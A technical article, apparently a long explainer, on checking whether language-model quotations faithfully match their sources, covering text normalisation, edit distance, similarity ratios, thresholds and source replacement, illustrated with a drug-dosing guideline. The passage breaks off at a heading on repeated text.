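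CopyGen needs examples too. With its networks trained on literature and code, Qwen3-8B scored 16.3% on contracts, the same as without CopyGen. But on literature, training on the other tasks worked almost as well as training on literature. CopyGen's main advantage over fine-tuning may be speed, because it can output a long verified passage in one step. It generated 901 tokens per second on average, compared with 59 for ordinary decoding. The random sequences account for much of that average, and on code the speed rose only from 58 to 91.

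#### What a low score means

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 56.0% on contracts, but some of the 44% of answers that failed may still have been copied verbatim, because an answer also fails if it includes too much or too little of the source. Suppose the expected answer is the first two sentences of the guideline. A model scores zero if it returns all three sentences, stops at "10 mg", or changes 10 mg to 50 mg. Only the last error adds something that isn't in the source, so it's the only one a verbatim check would catch.

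DeepSeek-V4-Pro's other scores also suggest that copying characters isn't its main difficulty. It reproduced 99.2% of the random sequences perfectly, and a model can't guess those from context. With contracts, it also has to find the right clauses, include their headings, stop in the right place and produce the correct format. A mistake in any clause makes the whole answer count as wrong. If a model got each of four clauses right 86.5% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right 56% of the time.

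Some of the expected answers are also questionable. In the paper's sample contract, a document code from the page layout interrupts a sentence, and the expected answer keeps it. A model that sensibly left out the code would score zero. In the sample from the literature task, the source contains the reference number "[33]" mid-passage, but the expected answer omits it. A perfect copy would therefore be marked wrong, and the expected answer would itself fail a strict verbatim check. Zhang and colleagues don't report how common such cases are.

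The paper describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as frontier models. The last two are small models from 2025 that OpenAI and Google built to be fast and cheap. They scored 33.3% and 41.8% on contracts, but these scores are weak evidence of how well the two companies' best models copy text in late 2026.

### Marking words with a classifier

A classifier reads the question and a section of the source, and gives each token a probability of being evidence. Software copies every stretch whose probability is above a cut-off. The Verbatim RAG framework can use such a classifier in place of a language model, and Recski and colleagues trained one for their library of research papers.

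The software cleans up the classifier's output with two rules. It joins neighbouring stretches separated by at most 20 characters, and it drops any stretch shorter than 10 characters. If the classifier marks all of the guideline's first sentence except "not", the gap is five characters long, including the spaces, so the software restores the word from the source. But if the classifier marks only "10 mg" in the second sentence, the software drops it as too short. Someone who needs doses, names or dates would have to change that rule.

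Training such a classifier requires many labelled examples, which are expensive if people write them. Recski and colleagues instead had a language model with 35 billion parameters mark the relevant passages for questions about 2,000 papers, which gave them about 21,000 training examples. The much smaller classifier then reached a word-level F1 of 53.6, against 46.7 for the model that had labelled its training data. It also beat GLM-5, the best language model in the test.

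| Extractor | Share of its words that people had also marked | Share of people's words that it found |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 65.4% | 45.4% |
| GLM-5 | 44.5% | 53.8% |
| Mistral Small, asked for broader passages | 34.2% | 73.0% |

The classifier selects less irrelevant text but misses more of the relevant text. Much of the difference comes from the 53 of 100 test sections that contained nothing relevant. The classifier returned nothing for 60 sections, while Mistral Small with the broader prompt returned nothing for only 35. A person searching a library may prefer the classifier because it saves them from reading irrelevant passages. In a drug guideline, where a missed exception could harm someone, it may matter more that Mistral Small found a higher share of the relevant text.

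The classifier's lead over GLM-5 is less certain than it looks from the scores. The test had only 20 distinct questions, so a few unusual ones could change the result. The researchers also tried four cut-offs for the classifier on the same 100 sections and reported the best, which gives the classifier some advantage. They chose the language models' prompts in the same way, but compared at most two per model. A version of the classifier they trained on several subjects scored 46.3, so some of the lead may also depend on training for this particular library.

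The classifier's passages often had poor boundaries as well. Only 27% of them lay entirely within a passage that people had marked, compared with 53% for GLM-5. Most of the words the classifier selected were correct, so many of its wrong selections must have been short. They would still look untidy in an answer, and a reader might wonder why they were there. However, the classifier took only about half a second per section on an ordinary processor, whereas large language models need specialised chips.

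### Exact copies of the wrong passage

GopherCite's results also show that exact copying does little to make a quote relevant. Menick and colleagues compared two simple systems, neither specially trained, on questions that called for an explanation. One used constrained decoding to quote its evidence. In the other, the model wrote only an answer, and software searched the page for the run of sentences that shared the most wording with it. Both systems showed genuine text from the page. Raters found the answer plausible and supported in 20.7% of cases with constrained decoding and 42.1% with the software search.

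The comparison somewhat favors the software search over constrained decoding. The search always returned two more sentences than the answer contained, so raters had more context. It also chose from eight answers, based on their overlap with the page. Still, simple word matching found better evidence than a 280-billion-parameter model that could quote only exact text.

Training helped the model choose better quotations, and so did generating several answers and picking one. Menick and colleagues trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and used it to rank the candidates. On the same questions, their best version of GopherCite gave a plausible and supported answer 46.3% of the time on its first attempt, and 66.9% when they took the highest-ranked of 16. They gave the ranking model only the question, the claim and the quotation, so it couldn't penalise a quotation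 for leaving out the next sentence in the document.

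## How fuzzy matching compares a quotation with its source

Curly quotation marks are one of several small differences that can make a plain string search reject a faithful quotation. A PDF may break a word across two lines, so the converted guideline has "kid-" at the end of one line and "ney" at the start of the next. Scanning software may read the "0" in "10 mg" as a capital O. The model may leave out a reference marker, such as "[33]", that appears in the middle of a sentence in a research paper. A shortened quotation contains an ellipsis that the source lacks.

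Transcripts of speech cause even more trouble. In *TimeStampEval*, McCammon (2025) searched automatic transcripts of speeches in the US Congress for quotations from the written record of the same speeches. "Clause 8 of Rule XX" in the record became "Clause 8 of Rule 20" in a transcript, and "LGBTQ+" became "L, G, B, T, Q, plus". Models told to quote verbatim still made small changes, such as "won't" for "will not". A developer can write a rule for each difference, but McCammon argues that the list soon becomes impossible to maintain. A checker can instead normalise the predictable differences and leave the rest to fuzzy matching.

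### Normalisation

Normalisation rewrites the quotation and the source by the same rules before the software compares them. Every rule discards some information, which occasionally matters. The table lists common steps in a workable order.

| Step | Difference it removes | What it can wrongly erase |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unify character codes | "é" stored as one character or as two | A superscript, so 10⁹ becomes 109 |
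| 2. Rejoin words split across lines | "kid-" and "ney" | The dash in a range, so "5-" and "10 mg" become "510 mg" |
| 3. Turn line breaks and repeated spaces into one space | Line breaks from a PDF | The gap between table columns, so neighbouring cells read as a sentence |
| 4. Unify quotation marks and dashes | Curly and straight marks | A minus sign, if the rule deletes dashes |
| 5. Remove reference markers | "[33]" | A range in brackets, such as "[5, 10]" |
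| 6. Convert to lower case | "The" and "the" | The difference between "US" and "us", or between mg and Mg |
| 7. Remove punctuation | A missing comma | A decimal point, so 2.5 mg becomes 25 mg |
| 8. Cut word endings | "patient" and "patients" | The difference between one tablet and several |

The order of the steps matters in two places. Step 2 has to come before step 3, because once a line break has become a space, the software can no longer detect that a word was split across lines. Step 5 has to come before step 7, because otherwise the software removes the brackets and leaves a stray 33 in the sentence.

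Narrower rules avoid most of the losses. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, defines a form called NFC that only merges different codes for the same character. Another form, NFKC, also flattens superscripts and turns "5½" into "51⁄2", so NFC is safer for a source that contains doses. The second step can require a letter on both sides of the hyphen, which protects "5-10 mg" but still turns "un-ionised" into "unionised" if the line breaks at the hyphen. The seventh step can keep a point between two digits and signs such as < and %.

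The software uses normalised text only for comparison. To highlight a passage or use source replacement, it has to map each position back to the original, which is easy to get wrong. LangExtract is a Google library that uses a language model to extract facts from a document and then marks where each one came from. *Alignment and Spans*, a guide to a version for the programming language Elixir, gives the example of "café au lait". The letter "é" takes up two bytes, so "au lait" starts at byte 6 but at character 5. A program that treats the byte position as a character position returns "u lait". If one "é" came earlier in the drug guideline, the same mistake would display "10 mg" as "0 mg".

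### Edit distance

Turning "should receive more" into "should not receive more than" takes two insertions, so the edit distance between them, counted in words, is 2. Ordinary edit distance doesn't work for checking quotations because it also counts all the source text outside the quoted passage. An exact copy of the guideline's first sentence is 28 edits away from the whole guideline, one for each word in the other two sentences.

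A small change to the calculation makes the rest of the source free. The software fills in a table with a row for each word of the quotation and a column for each word of the source. Each cell holds the fewest edits that turn the quotation, up to that row, into some stretch of the source that ends at that column. The top row stands for an empty quotation and contains only zeros, which lets a match start anywhere at no cost. The first column counts upwards, because matching words to nothing means deleting them. Every other cell follows from its neighbours:

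D(i, j) = min( D(i−1, j−1) + c, D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1 )

c is 0 if the two words are the same and 1 if they differ. The first option matches or replaces a word, the second deletes a word from the quotation, and the third inserts a word from the source.

| | (nothing) | should | not | receive | more | than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(nothing)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **should** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
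| **receive** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **more** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The smallest number in the last row is the number of edits between the quotation and its best match in the source. Here it is 1, under "more", so the best match ends at that word. No inexact quotation can score better than 1, yet this one means the opposite of the source.

The table gives the end of the match, and the software traces back through the cells to find the start. Here, three stretches of the source tie. The software can insert "not" and get "should not receive more", replace "should" with "not" and get "not receive more", or delete "should" and get "receive more". If it picks the last, source replacement shows the reader "receive more", which is verbatim but still leaves out the "not".

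Choosing the longest of the tied stretches fixes this example. The tie arises because only one word comes before the gap. If the model copies the whole sentence without "not", six words come before the gap, and dropping them would take six edits instead of one. Counting edits in characters also breaks the tie, because restoring "not" and its space takes four edits, while dropping "should" and its space takes seven.

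#### A search that always finds something

An older version of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, allows too many errors in this kind of search. Its code searches for the quotation with no errors allowed, then one, then two, and so on up to about 100. Each deleted character counts as one error, so any quotation shorter than 100 characters can match, if necessary by having all its characters deleted. The guideline's first sentence has 92 characters, so the code would also return a position in the source for an invented sentence of that length. It returns the position without the number of errors, so the output doesn't show whether the quotation is a perfect copy or an invention.

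The code also inserts the quotation into a search pattern without marking its punctuation as literal text, so a full stop matches any character. A search for "2.5 mg" therefore matches "225 mg" with no errors.

### Similarity ratios

Many developers use a ready-made similarity score instead of writing the table themselves. The programming language Python includes a module called difflib, which computes a ratio that Python's documentation defines as 2M/T, where M is the number of matching elements and T is the total number of elements in both texts. "abcd" and "bcde" have three matching letters and eight letters in total, so their ratio is 2 × 3 / 8 = 0.75.

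To find M, difflib finds the longest stretch the two texts share, then repeats the search in the text on each side of it. Between "should receive more" and "should not receive more", it finds "receive more" first and then "should". Three words match, and the two texts have seven words in total, so the ratio is 2 × 3 / 7, or about 0.86.

#### The whole-passage mistake

The ratio measures how similar two whole texts are, and a quotation is normally much shorter than the passage it comes from. If an exact quotation has length q and the passage has length p, then M is q and T is q + p, so the score is

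2q / (q + p)

The guideline's 17-word first sentence scores 34/62, or 0.55, against the 45-word guideline. A perfect copy can't do any better.

Subramanian, Gungor and Elango (2026), in *Models for minimalist RAG*, appear to have made this mistake. They trained B1ade-1B, a small language model that answers questions from retrieved passages, and measured how accurately it quoted them. The code in their appendix computes difflib's ratio between the quotation and each whole passage and keeps the highest score. A score of at least 0.8 counts as an exact or very close quote, and anything below 0.5 as inaccurate or fabricated. An exact quotation therefore reaches 0.8 only if it is at least two thirds as long as the passage, and it falls below 0.5 if it is less than a third as long.

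Applied to the guideline, with lengths in characters, this code would give the following results:

| Quotation | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence, copied exactly | 0.58 | Partial quote or paraphrase |
| Second sentence, copied exactly | 0.42 | Inaccurate or fabricated |
| Third sentence, copied exactly | 0.48 | Inaccurate or fabricated |
| Whole guideline without the word "not" | 0.99 | Exact or very close |

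Subramanian and colleagues report that 494 of B1ade-1B's 1,274 quotations (38.8%) were accurate. If they used this code on passages of ordinary paragraph length, the true share is probably much higher. Qwen-1.5B scored 49.2%, but the comparison between the models is also doubtful because a model can score higher on this measure just by quoting longer stretches of text.

A second problem in difflib affects passages of 200 items or more. According to Python's documentation, the module then treats an item as junk if its repeats make up over 1% of the text. The rule makes some sense for lines of code, but it works badly for letters, because most of them are that common in English. The guideline has 225 characters, and every character in "had a serious" occurs in it at least four times, which is enough to count as junk. That exact quotation therefore scores 0. According to documentation hosted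 by Chromium, difflib checks only the second of the two texts for junk of this kind, so swapping them can change the score. Developers can turn the rule off with a setting called autojunk.

#### Partial ratios

To avoid the whole-passage mistake, we can compare the quotation with stretches of the source about as long as the quotation itself. RapidFuzz, the open-source library McCammon used, does this with a function called the partial ratio. It slides the shorter text along the longer one and returns the best score it finds. With this function, the guideline's first sentence scores 1.0, as it should.

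The function always searches for the shorter text inside the longer one, and the shorter text isn't always the quotation. If a passage contains only the sentence about the specialist review, and the model quotes it and adds "No monitoring is needed", the function finds the whole passage inside the quotation and returns a perfect score, even though the model invented part of the quotation. A checker should therefore reject, or at least examine separately, any quotation longer than the passage.

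Some tools cut the source into overlapping windows in advance. *Quote Verification Algorithm*, the documentation of a quotation checker for researchers, describes windows 1.1 times as long as the longest quotation, each overlapping the next by 30%. If the longest quotation has 200 characters, each window has 220, the overlap is 66, and a new window starts every 154 characters. Only quotations of up to 66 characters are certain to fit inside one window. The 200-character quotation fits from about one in seven starting positions. The tool therefore extends the search into the neighbouring windows when a match touches the edge of its window. An overlap as long as the longest quotation would avoid the problem but require many more windows.

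### Matching words in order

A different approach finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. LangExtract originally used difflib for fuzzy matching, but in version 1.3.0 Google replaced it with a subsequence method to make the search faster on large extractions.

Checking word order alone is too weak a test, because all five words of "Patients should receive 10 mg" occur in the guideline in that order. The Elixir version of LangExtract, which follows version 1.6.0 of Google's library, therefore sets two limits, which LangExtract's reference pages define. Coverage, the share of the quotation's words that match, must be at least 0.75 by default. Density, the number of matched words divided by the length of the source stretch that contains them, must be at least a third.

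Matching all five words takes a stretch of 25 words, from "Patients" at the start of the guideline to "10 mg" in the second sentence. The density is only 0.2, so the match fails. But the software may also leave a word unmatched. If it skips "10" and uses the "mg" in the first sentence, it matches four of the five words, for a coverage of 0.8. These four words lie within a stretch of 12, for a density of exactly one third. This meets both limits, so the false instruction matches "Patients with reduced kidney function should not receive more than 5 mg". A slightly stricter density limit would reject it. Source replacement would also protect the reader, because the matched stretch contains the "not" and the right dose.

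#### What happens before the fuzzy match

The software reaches this test only after three others. It first looks for exact matches for all the extractions together, keeping them in the order the model produced them. If the model extracts "10 mg" twice, the software matches the first to the sentence about the specialist review and the second to the one about the trial. If the model extracts "10 mg" only once, for the trial, the software still picks the first occurrence, which puts the right text in the wrong place. Next, the software searches for each unmatched extraction separately, ignoring letter case.

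The third test accepts an extraction even if only its opening words occur in the source. LangExtract gives such a match the status "lesser" and marks only the words it found. When the model copies the guideline's first sentence without "not", this test succeeds, so the fuzzy match doesn't run. LangExtract marks only "Patients with reduced kidney function should", which ends just before the missing word. If a developer turns this test off, the fuzzy match runs with a coverage of 1.0 and a density of 0.94, and marks the whole source sentence, including "not".

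The opening-words test is mainly for quotations that a model has stitched together. McCammon gives a real example in which GPT-5 had to return the last three sentences of a speech about police officers who died after the attack on the US Capitol. It returned two consecutive sentences and then the final one, omitting two in between without indicating the gap. The final sentence begins "That is not happening". In the speech, "that" refers to a plaque to honour the officers, which the omitted text mentions. In the stitched version, it seems to refer to recognition from the people they rescued. LangExtract's test would mark the first two sentences and drop the third.

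If all four tests fail, the extraction stays in the results without a position. LangExtract's introduction tells developers to filter these extractions out themselves, so a program without this filter will pass along text that the software never found in the source.

### Characters or words

Edit distance, ratios and subsequences all work on either characters or words. The choice changes which errors look serious.

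| Change to the guideline's first sentence | Edits in characters (of 92) | Edits in words (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| "5 mg" becomes "50 mg" | 1 | 1 |
| "should not" becomes "shouldn't" | 2 | 2 |
| "not" disappears | 4 | 1 |
| One misread letter in each of five words | 5 | 5 |

Comparing characters suits scanned documents. Five misread letters in a sentence can change about 5% of its characters but 29% of its words, so a checker that counts words would need a very lenient threshold to accept the sentence. Spacing differences also count for less, since changing "10mg" to "10 mg" takes one character edit but two word edits.

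Comparing word by word rather than character by character makes a missing "not" slightly easier to notice, because the word is 6% of the sentence's words but 4% of its characters. It also prevents a match from starting inside a number, such as matching "0 patients" to the end of "40 patients".

Neither unit ranks the errors by importance. In both columns, the tenfold overdose counts as a smaller difference than the harmless contraction, and the misread letters, which a reader would mentally correct at once, count as the largest. Any threshold that accepts the badly scanned sentence will also accept the overdose.

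### Long sources

The number of cells in the edit-distance table is the length of the quotation times the length of the source. For a source of 200,000 words, or about a million characters, the 17-word sentence takes 3.4 million cells when comparing words and about 92 million when comparing characters. To find only the distance, a computer can keep just one column in memory at a time, but it still has to calculate every cell.

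difflib can be much slower. *Improvement on current `difflib.SequenceMatcher` algorithm*, a post on Python's discussion forum, gives timings for the worst case: 10.6 seconds for texts of 10,000 items and about an hour and a half for 100,000. The proposed improvement cut these to 0.2 and 31 seconds. Ordinary prose shouldn't come close to the worst case, but a service that accepts documents from strangers can't count on ordinary prose.

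Recent models usually copy correctly, so a checker can run the fast exact search first and use fuzzy matching only if that finds no match. It can also limit the search to the sections that the model had in its input, which saves time and prevents a quotation from matching a similar sentence in an unrelated chapter.

For the remaining cases, a word search can find the likely place in the source before the slower comparison begins. *Quote Verification Algorithm* uses BM25, a standard scoring method that gives more weight to rare words, to pick a window of text, then trims it to the quotation with difflib. It also compares the embeddings of the two texts. This can help recognise a paraphrase, but embeddings often place a sentence and its negation close together, so a high similarity score is poor evidence that the quotation is faithful.

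### Quotations with ellipses

Fuzzy matching treats an honest ellipsis as a large error. The quotation "two of the 40 patients … had a serious bleed" leaves out "who took 10 mg", which counts as four edits in a quotation of nine words. A threshold loose enough to accept it would also accept almost anything else.

The better method is to split the quotation at the ellipsis and match the pieces separately. "Two of the 40 patients" and "had a serious bleed" then both match exactly. *Quote Verification Algorithm* describes this for a quotation that gives only the beginning and end of a passage. The software finds both parts, then marks everything from the start of the first to the end of the second. Source replacement would then restore the omitted words. If a quotation has several ellipses, the software should search for each piece only after the end of the previous one. Otherwise, the model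 could rearrange the source and the quotation would still pass.

The tool splits a quotation at the ellipsis character or at three or more full stops. GopherCite wrote its ellipses in square brackets, so splitting there would leave a bracket attached to each piece, and the pieces would fail an exact search unless normalisation removed the brackets first.

The tool can also limit the distance between the two parts, but doesn't by default, so a quotation could join the start of one chapter to the end of another. Even a short gap can omit a condition or a "not".

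### Fuzzy matching followed by a model

Fuzzy matching can find roughly the right place in a source, but it is bad at recognising meaning. McCammon combined it with a language model to automatically produce a podcast with clips of speeches from Congress. This required the exact start and end time of each quotation in the audio. RapidFuzz's partial ratio first finds the most similar part of the transcript. A language model then reads only a short excerpt around that part and returns the times.

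To test it, McCammon took 60 passages of one to ten sentences from the 2,772-sentence transcript of a four-hour session. Gemini 2.5 Pro reworded them lightly, with contractions, synonyms and different punctuation. Six models from Google and OpenAI then searched for each passage three times with the whole transcript as input and three times with only the excerpt.

| | Whole transcript | Excerpt from fuzzy matching |
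|---|---|---|
| Average time per search | 16.1 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| Average cost per correct answer | $0.0547 | $0.0045 |

The two-stage search was also more accurate, by 4 to 50 percentage points depending on the model, and weaker models gained the most. Much of the gain probably comes from the input having about 99% fewer sentences. In a control test with unaltered passages, even weak models got nearly everything right when given only an excerpt. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may gain less in accuracy, but reading 99% less text will still be cheaper. For truly verbatim quotations, McCammon recommends using no language model.

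A common error was to return a time one sentence too early or too late. That spoils a podcast clip, and in the drug guideline, stopping one sentence early would leave out the specialist exception. The rate of these errors was 12–16% when the prompt gave the times before each sentence of the transcript and put the request last, and about 5% when it gave each sentence before its times and put the request first.

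A search can also report a match for a passage that isn't in the source. This is a risk in a two-stage search because the fuzzy stage can always find some part of the source that is most similar to the quotation, however poor the match. In a separate test on ten transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 95–100% of the passages that were absent.

These figures measure how well the system finds a passage, not how well it checks one. McCammon's test counts a reworded passage as correctly found, and the paper gives "costing jobs" and "destroying jobs" as an example of a difference that a search has to tolerate. Someone checking a quotation would want to know about that change. The two-stage search is therefore most useful with source replacement, where the system needs only the passage's location and then displays the source's exact words.

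## Choosing a threshold and acting on the result

Fuzzy matching returns a score and a position in the source. The developer has to decide which scores are high enough, and what the system should do with a passage that matches only approximately. Published systems set very different thresholds, largely because they use the match for different purposes.

### Published thresholds

Amar and colleagues start with an exact search that ignores letter case. If that finds nothing, their software searches for the stretch of source text with the smallest edit distance from the passage. It takes the first one if several tie, and discards the passage if none is close enough. They also tried looser limits, which made the search much slower and helped little or not at all.

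*OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses fuzzy matching to keep invented evidence out of reports on research papers. A language model compares a new paper with earlier ones and judges whether any of them undercuts its claims to originality. If the model judges that one does, it must quote both papers verbatim to support that judgement. The developers ran the system on more than 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and published the reports, so an invented quotation could harm a real author.

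*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models cite publications that don't exist. Its metric, CiteVal, looks up each citation in CrossRef, a registry of scholarly publications, and compares the cited title with the registered one.

Software libraries also have default thresholds. LangExtract's Elixir version combines coverage with density. LeXtract, another extraction library, uses Jaro similarity, which scores two texts by how many characters they share in roughly the same places.

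| System | Limit | Purpose of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Amar and colleagues | Word edit distance up to 15% of the output, and at most 10 words | Find the span the model meant to copy |
| OpenNovelty | Confidence above 0.6 | Remove invented evidence from a report |
| LangExtract, Elixir version | Coverage of at least 0.75 and density of at least a third | Mark where an extraction came from |
| LeXtract | Jaro similarity of at least 0.85 | Mark where an extraction came from |
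| CiteVal | Title similarity of at least 90% | Check that a cited publication exists |

Each of these limits would accept the guideline's first sentence with 50 mg in place of 5 mg. The 15% rule allows two word edits in a sentence of that length, so it would also accept "Patients with reduced kidney function should receive more than 50 mg of the drug per day". The 15% rule comes from a system that uses source replacement, so its readers never see such alterations.

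The numbers also measure different things. OpenNovelty's 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of a quotation matches. The software looks for pieces of the quotation, called anchors, that are at least 20 characters long. It counts an anchor as found if at least 60% of its words match, and then calculates

confidence = 0.7 × c + 0.3 × h

where c is the average share of matching words in the anchors it found, and h is the share of all anchors that it found. If there are more than 300 tokens between one found anchor and the next, it halves the result.

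Halving the confidence leaves at most 0.5, so a quotation whose pieces lie far apart in the source always fails. But the formula can give a high confidence to a quotation that is mostly invented. If one anchor out of ten matches perfectly and the other nine don't match at all, c is 1 and h is 0.1, so the confidence is 0.73 and the check, implemented as written, would pass the quotation.

The older LangChain code has no effective threshold because it keeps allowing more errors until something matches, stopping at about 100 regardless of the quotation's length. A 400-character quotation therefore has to be about 75% similar to some part of the source, but a 200-character quotation only 50%. A developer could fix this by making the limit proportional to the quotation's length and returning the position along with the number of errors, which the code already has when the search succeeds.

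### An audit of three thresholds

Before choosing a 90% threshold, Abu Ahmad and colleagues checked 115 citations by hand and counted both kinds of error. Their reported scores imply that 34 were genuine and 81 invented, and that a 95% threshold produced about five false acceptances and six false rejections.

| Threshold | Invented citations accepted (of 81) | Genuine citations rejected (of 34) | Accuracy |
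|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 1 | 78% |
| 90% | 8 | 3 | 90% |
| 95% | about 5 | 6 | 90% |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% removed 16 false acceptances and added two false rejections. Raising it to 95% replaced false acceptances with false rejections, because genuine titles with a missing subtitle or a formatting fault no longer matched. Accuracy is the same at 90% and 95%, so it can't help someone who considers one kind of error worse choose between them.

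The model's error rate also affects the choice of threshold. Most of the citations in the audit were invented, which makes a strict threshold attractive. But suppose a model alters only 20 of 1,000 quotations, and the checker has the same error rates as CiteVal at 90%. The checker would accept about two altered quotations and reject about 86 faithful ones, so more than four fifths of its rejections would be mistakes.

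CiteVal's 90% threshold doesn't carry over to quotations, because CiteVal matches titles. A title only has to identify a publication, and it still does with a word missing. An invented title usually differs from every real one in several words, but the most dangerous change to a quotation can be a single character.

### Why no threshold is safe

The guideline's first sentence has 91 characters without its full stop. For each number of edits, one change could injure a patient and another wouldn't matter.

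| Character edits | Similarity | Harmful change | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | "5 mg" becomes "50 mg" | A scanner misreads one letter of "kidney" |
| 3 | 96.7% | "per day" becomes "per dose" | A scanner misreads three letters |
| 4 | 95.6% | "not" disappears | "of the drug" becomes "of drug" |

A threshold of 96% rejects the sentence without "not" and accepts the one with three misread letters, as a developer would want, but it also accepts the tenfold overdose. Rejecting the overdose requires a threshold above 98.9%, which would also reject a faithful quotation with a single misread letter.

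Longer quotations make this worse. A harmful change takes the same few edits however long the quotation is, while scanning errors accumulate with length. Suppose a scanner misreads two letters in every 100 characters:

| Length in characters | "5 mg" becomes "50 mg" | "not" disappears | Scanning errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.0% | 92.0% | 98.0% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| 200 | 99.5% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
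| 400 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

In a 400-character quotation, both harmful versions are closer to the source than the harmless one. A threshold of 99% would reject the faithful quotation at every length and still accept the 400-character quotation without "not". Limiting the number of character edits instead of the percentage helps a little. A limit of three edits catches the missing "not" at any length, but it rejects faithful scans longer than about 150 characters and never catches the overdose.

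### Removing harmless differences first

If a checker rejects too many faithful quotations, finding out why they fail is often more useful than lowering the threshold. LangExtract's *Changelog* (2026) gives an example from the Elixir version. In a test on names, the software failed to find 49 extractions and found another 44 only through fuzzy matching. It had been treating a possessive such as "Tooke's" as one word, so the extraction "Tooke" didn't match it. After the developers changed how the software splits words, the two counts fell to 0 and 3. Lowering the threshold wouldn't have helped with one-word names, because a single word either matches or doesn't.

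Other changes had similar effects on passages of dialogue. A new matching method raised the share of exact matches from 77.5% to 93.7%. Switching the model's output format from YAML to JSON cut the number of fuzzy matches from 68 to 17. The developers also added an instruction to every prompt that extractions must be exact pieces of the source. Without it, the model had produced dozens of passages that it had stitched together or repeated from the examples in the prompt.

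These results come from one library's own tests, and an exact match can still point to the wrong place. But if 94% of passages match exactly, a loose threshold can let bad passages through only among the remaining 6%. Requiring an exact match also rejects fewer usable passages when harmless differences are rare.

### Exact checks for dangerous words

A checker can allow misread letters in most of a quotation but require an exact match for words where an error is most likely to cause harm. These include numbers, units, negations, names, and words such as "may" and "must" that determine how strong a statement is.

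The software finds the best match in the source. It then lists the protected words in the quotation and in the matched span, in order, and rejects the quotation if the lists differ, regardless of their similarity score. For the guideline's first sentence, the source's list might be "should, not, more than, 5, mg, per day". If the quotation's list has "50" instead of "5", or lacks "not", the software rejects it.

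Two shortcuts can make the check miss changed doses. One is to check only whether each number appears somewhere in the source. If the model changes 5 mg to 10 mg in the first sentence, the quotation still passes because the source's second sentence contains "10 mg". The other is to ignore the order of the numbers. If the model swaps the doses in the first two sentences, the quotation passes because it contains the same numbers as the source, even though it now sets the normal limit at 10 mg and says a specialist may raise it to 5 mg.

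Even a careful version has gaps, because no list of dangerous words is complete. "Patients with normal kidney function should not receive more than 5 mg" applies the limit to the wrong people without changing a number, a unit or a negation. In the second sentence, replacing "after a specialist review" with "before a specialist review" lets someone raise the dose without waiting for the review. Words such as "unless", "without" and "except" can negate just as "not" does. Names need their own list or software that recognises them, and a list doesn't protect drug names that are missing from it. Hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and hydralazine, a drug for high blood pressure, differ in only three letters.

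The check also produces false rejections. "Five" and "5" mean the same, as do "mg" and "milligrams", but the check can reject one in place of the other unless a developer writes a conversion for each pair. Sometimes the error is in the source. If scanning software has turned "10 mg" into "1O mg", with a capital O, and the model writes "10 mg", the check rejects the correct version. A person has to look at the original page to see which is right.

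A developer can instead list the kinds of difference that are harmless, such as a contraction or a common misreading of a letter. The software then compares the two texts word by word and accepts only those differences. This is safer for a drug guideline, because an omission from the list causes a false rejection rather than a false acceptance. Scanning software often misreads "rn" as "m", but a rule that allows this everywhere could also accept one name in place of another.

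### Four responses to an approximate match

| Response | What the reader sees | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the model's wording | The model's version, in quotation marks | Any alteration within the tolerance reaches the reader |
| Replace it with the source's wording | The matched words of the source | The match may be in the wrong place or have the wrong boundaries |
| Ask the model to try again | A new version, if it passes | Delay, and more chances for a bad quotation to pass |
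| Reject the passage | Nothing, or a notice | The reader may miss something important |

Accepting the model's wording is hard to justify when the software has already found the matching words in the source. It makes sense mainly when the source's text is worse than the model's, for instance when the model has silently corrected misspellings in a badly scanned document. In that case, the reader should know that the text isn't an exact copy.

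Retrying works well against occasional slips. If the model miscopies a passage one time in five, and its attempts are independent, it will fail three times in a row less than 1% of the time. But each retry also gives the checker another chance to accept a wrong quotation. Suppose the checker accepts 10% of altered quotations, and the passage the model is trying to quote doesn't exist. The chance that one of three invented versions gets through is 27%. A system should limit the number of retries and require an exact match on each one.

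Rejection is right when nothing in the source comes close, as long as the system tells the reader that a passage is missing.

A system for the drug guideline could combine these approaches. It would show exact matches unchanged. For other passages, it would use fuzzy matching only to locate the source text, and would replace the model's wording with the source's. If the search found nothing close enough, the system would retry once and, if that also failed, tell the reader that it couldn't verify a passage.

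### What source replacement does and doesn't fix

With source replacement, the software uses the model's quotation only to find a passage, then displays the source's own text. "50 mg" therefore can't appear in a quotation unless the source contains it. The threshold can be looser, because it only has to confirm that the software found the right passage. Without a threshold, the system would replace an invented quotation with an unrelated sentence and present that as evidence.

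#### Wrong location

Suppose a guideline contains these two sentences:

> "Adults should not receive more than 10 mg of the drug per day. Children should not receive more than 5 mg of the drug per day."

Suppose a guideline says "Adults should not receive more than 10 mg of the drug per day" and then "Children should not receive more than 5 mg of the drug per day". A model trying to quote the second sentence writes "Children should not receive more than 10 mg of the drug per day", which differs from each sentence by one word. The tie-breaking rule of Amar and colleagues selects the first sentence, so a reader who asked about children sees the limit for adults. The reader can at least notice the mistake from the word "Adults". If the guideline named each group only in a heading and then said "The limit is 10 mg" or "The limit is 5 mg", the quotation would not show which group it applied to.

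When two passages score almost the same, the software can treat the match as ambiguous instead of picking one. It can also have the model return the section title with the quotation, then search only that section.

#### Repeated text

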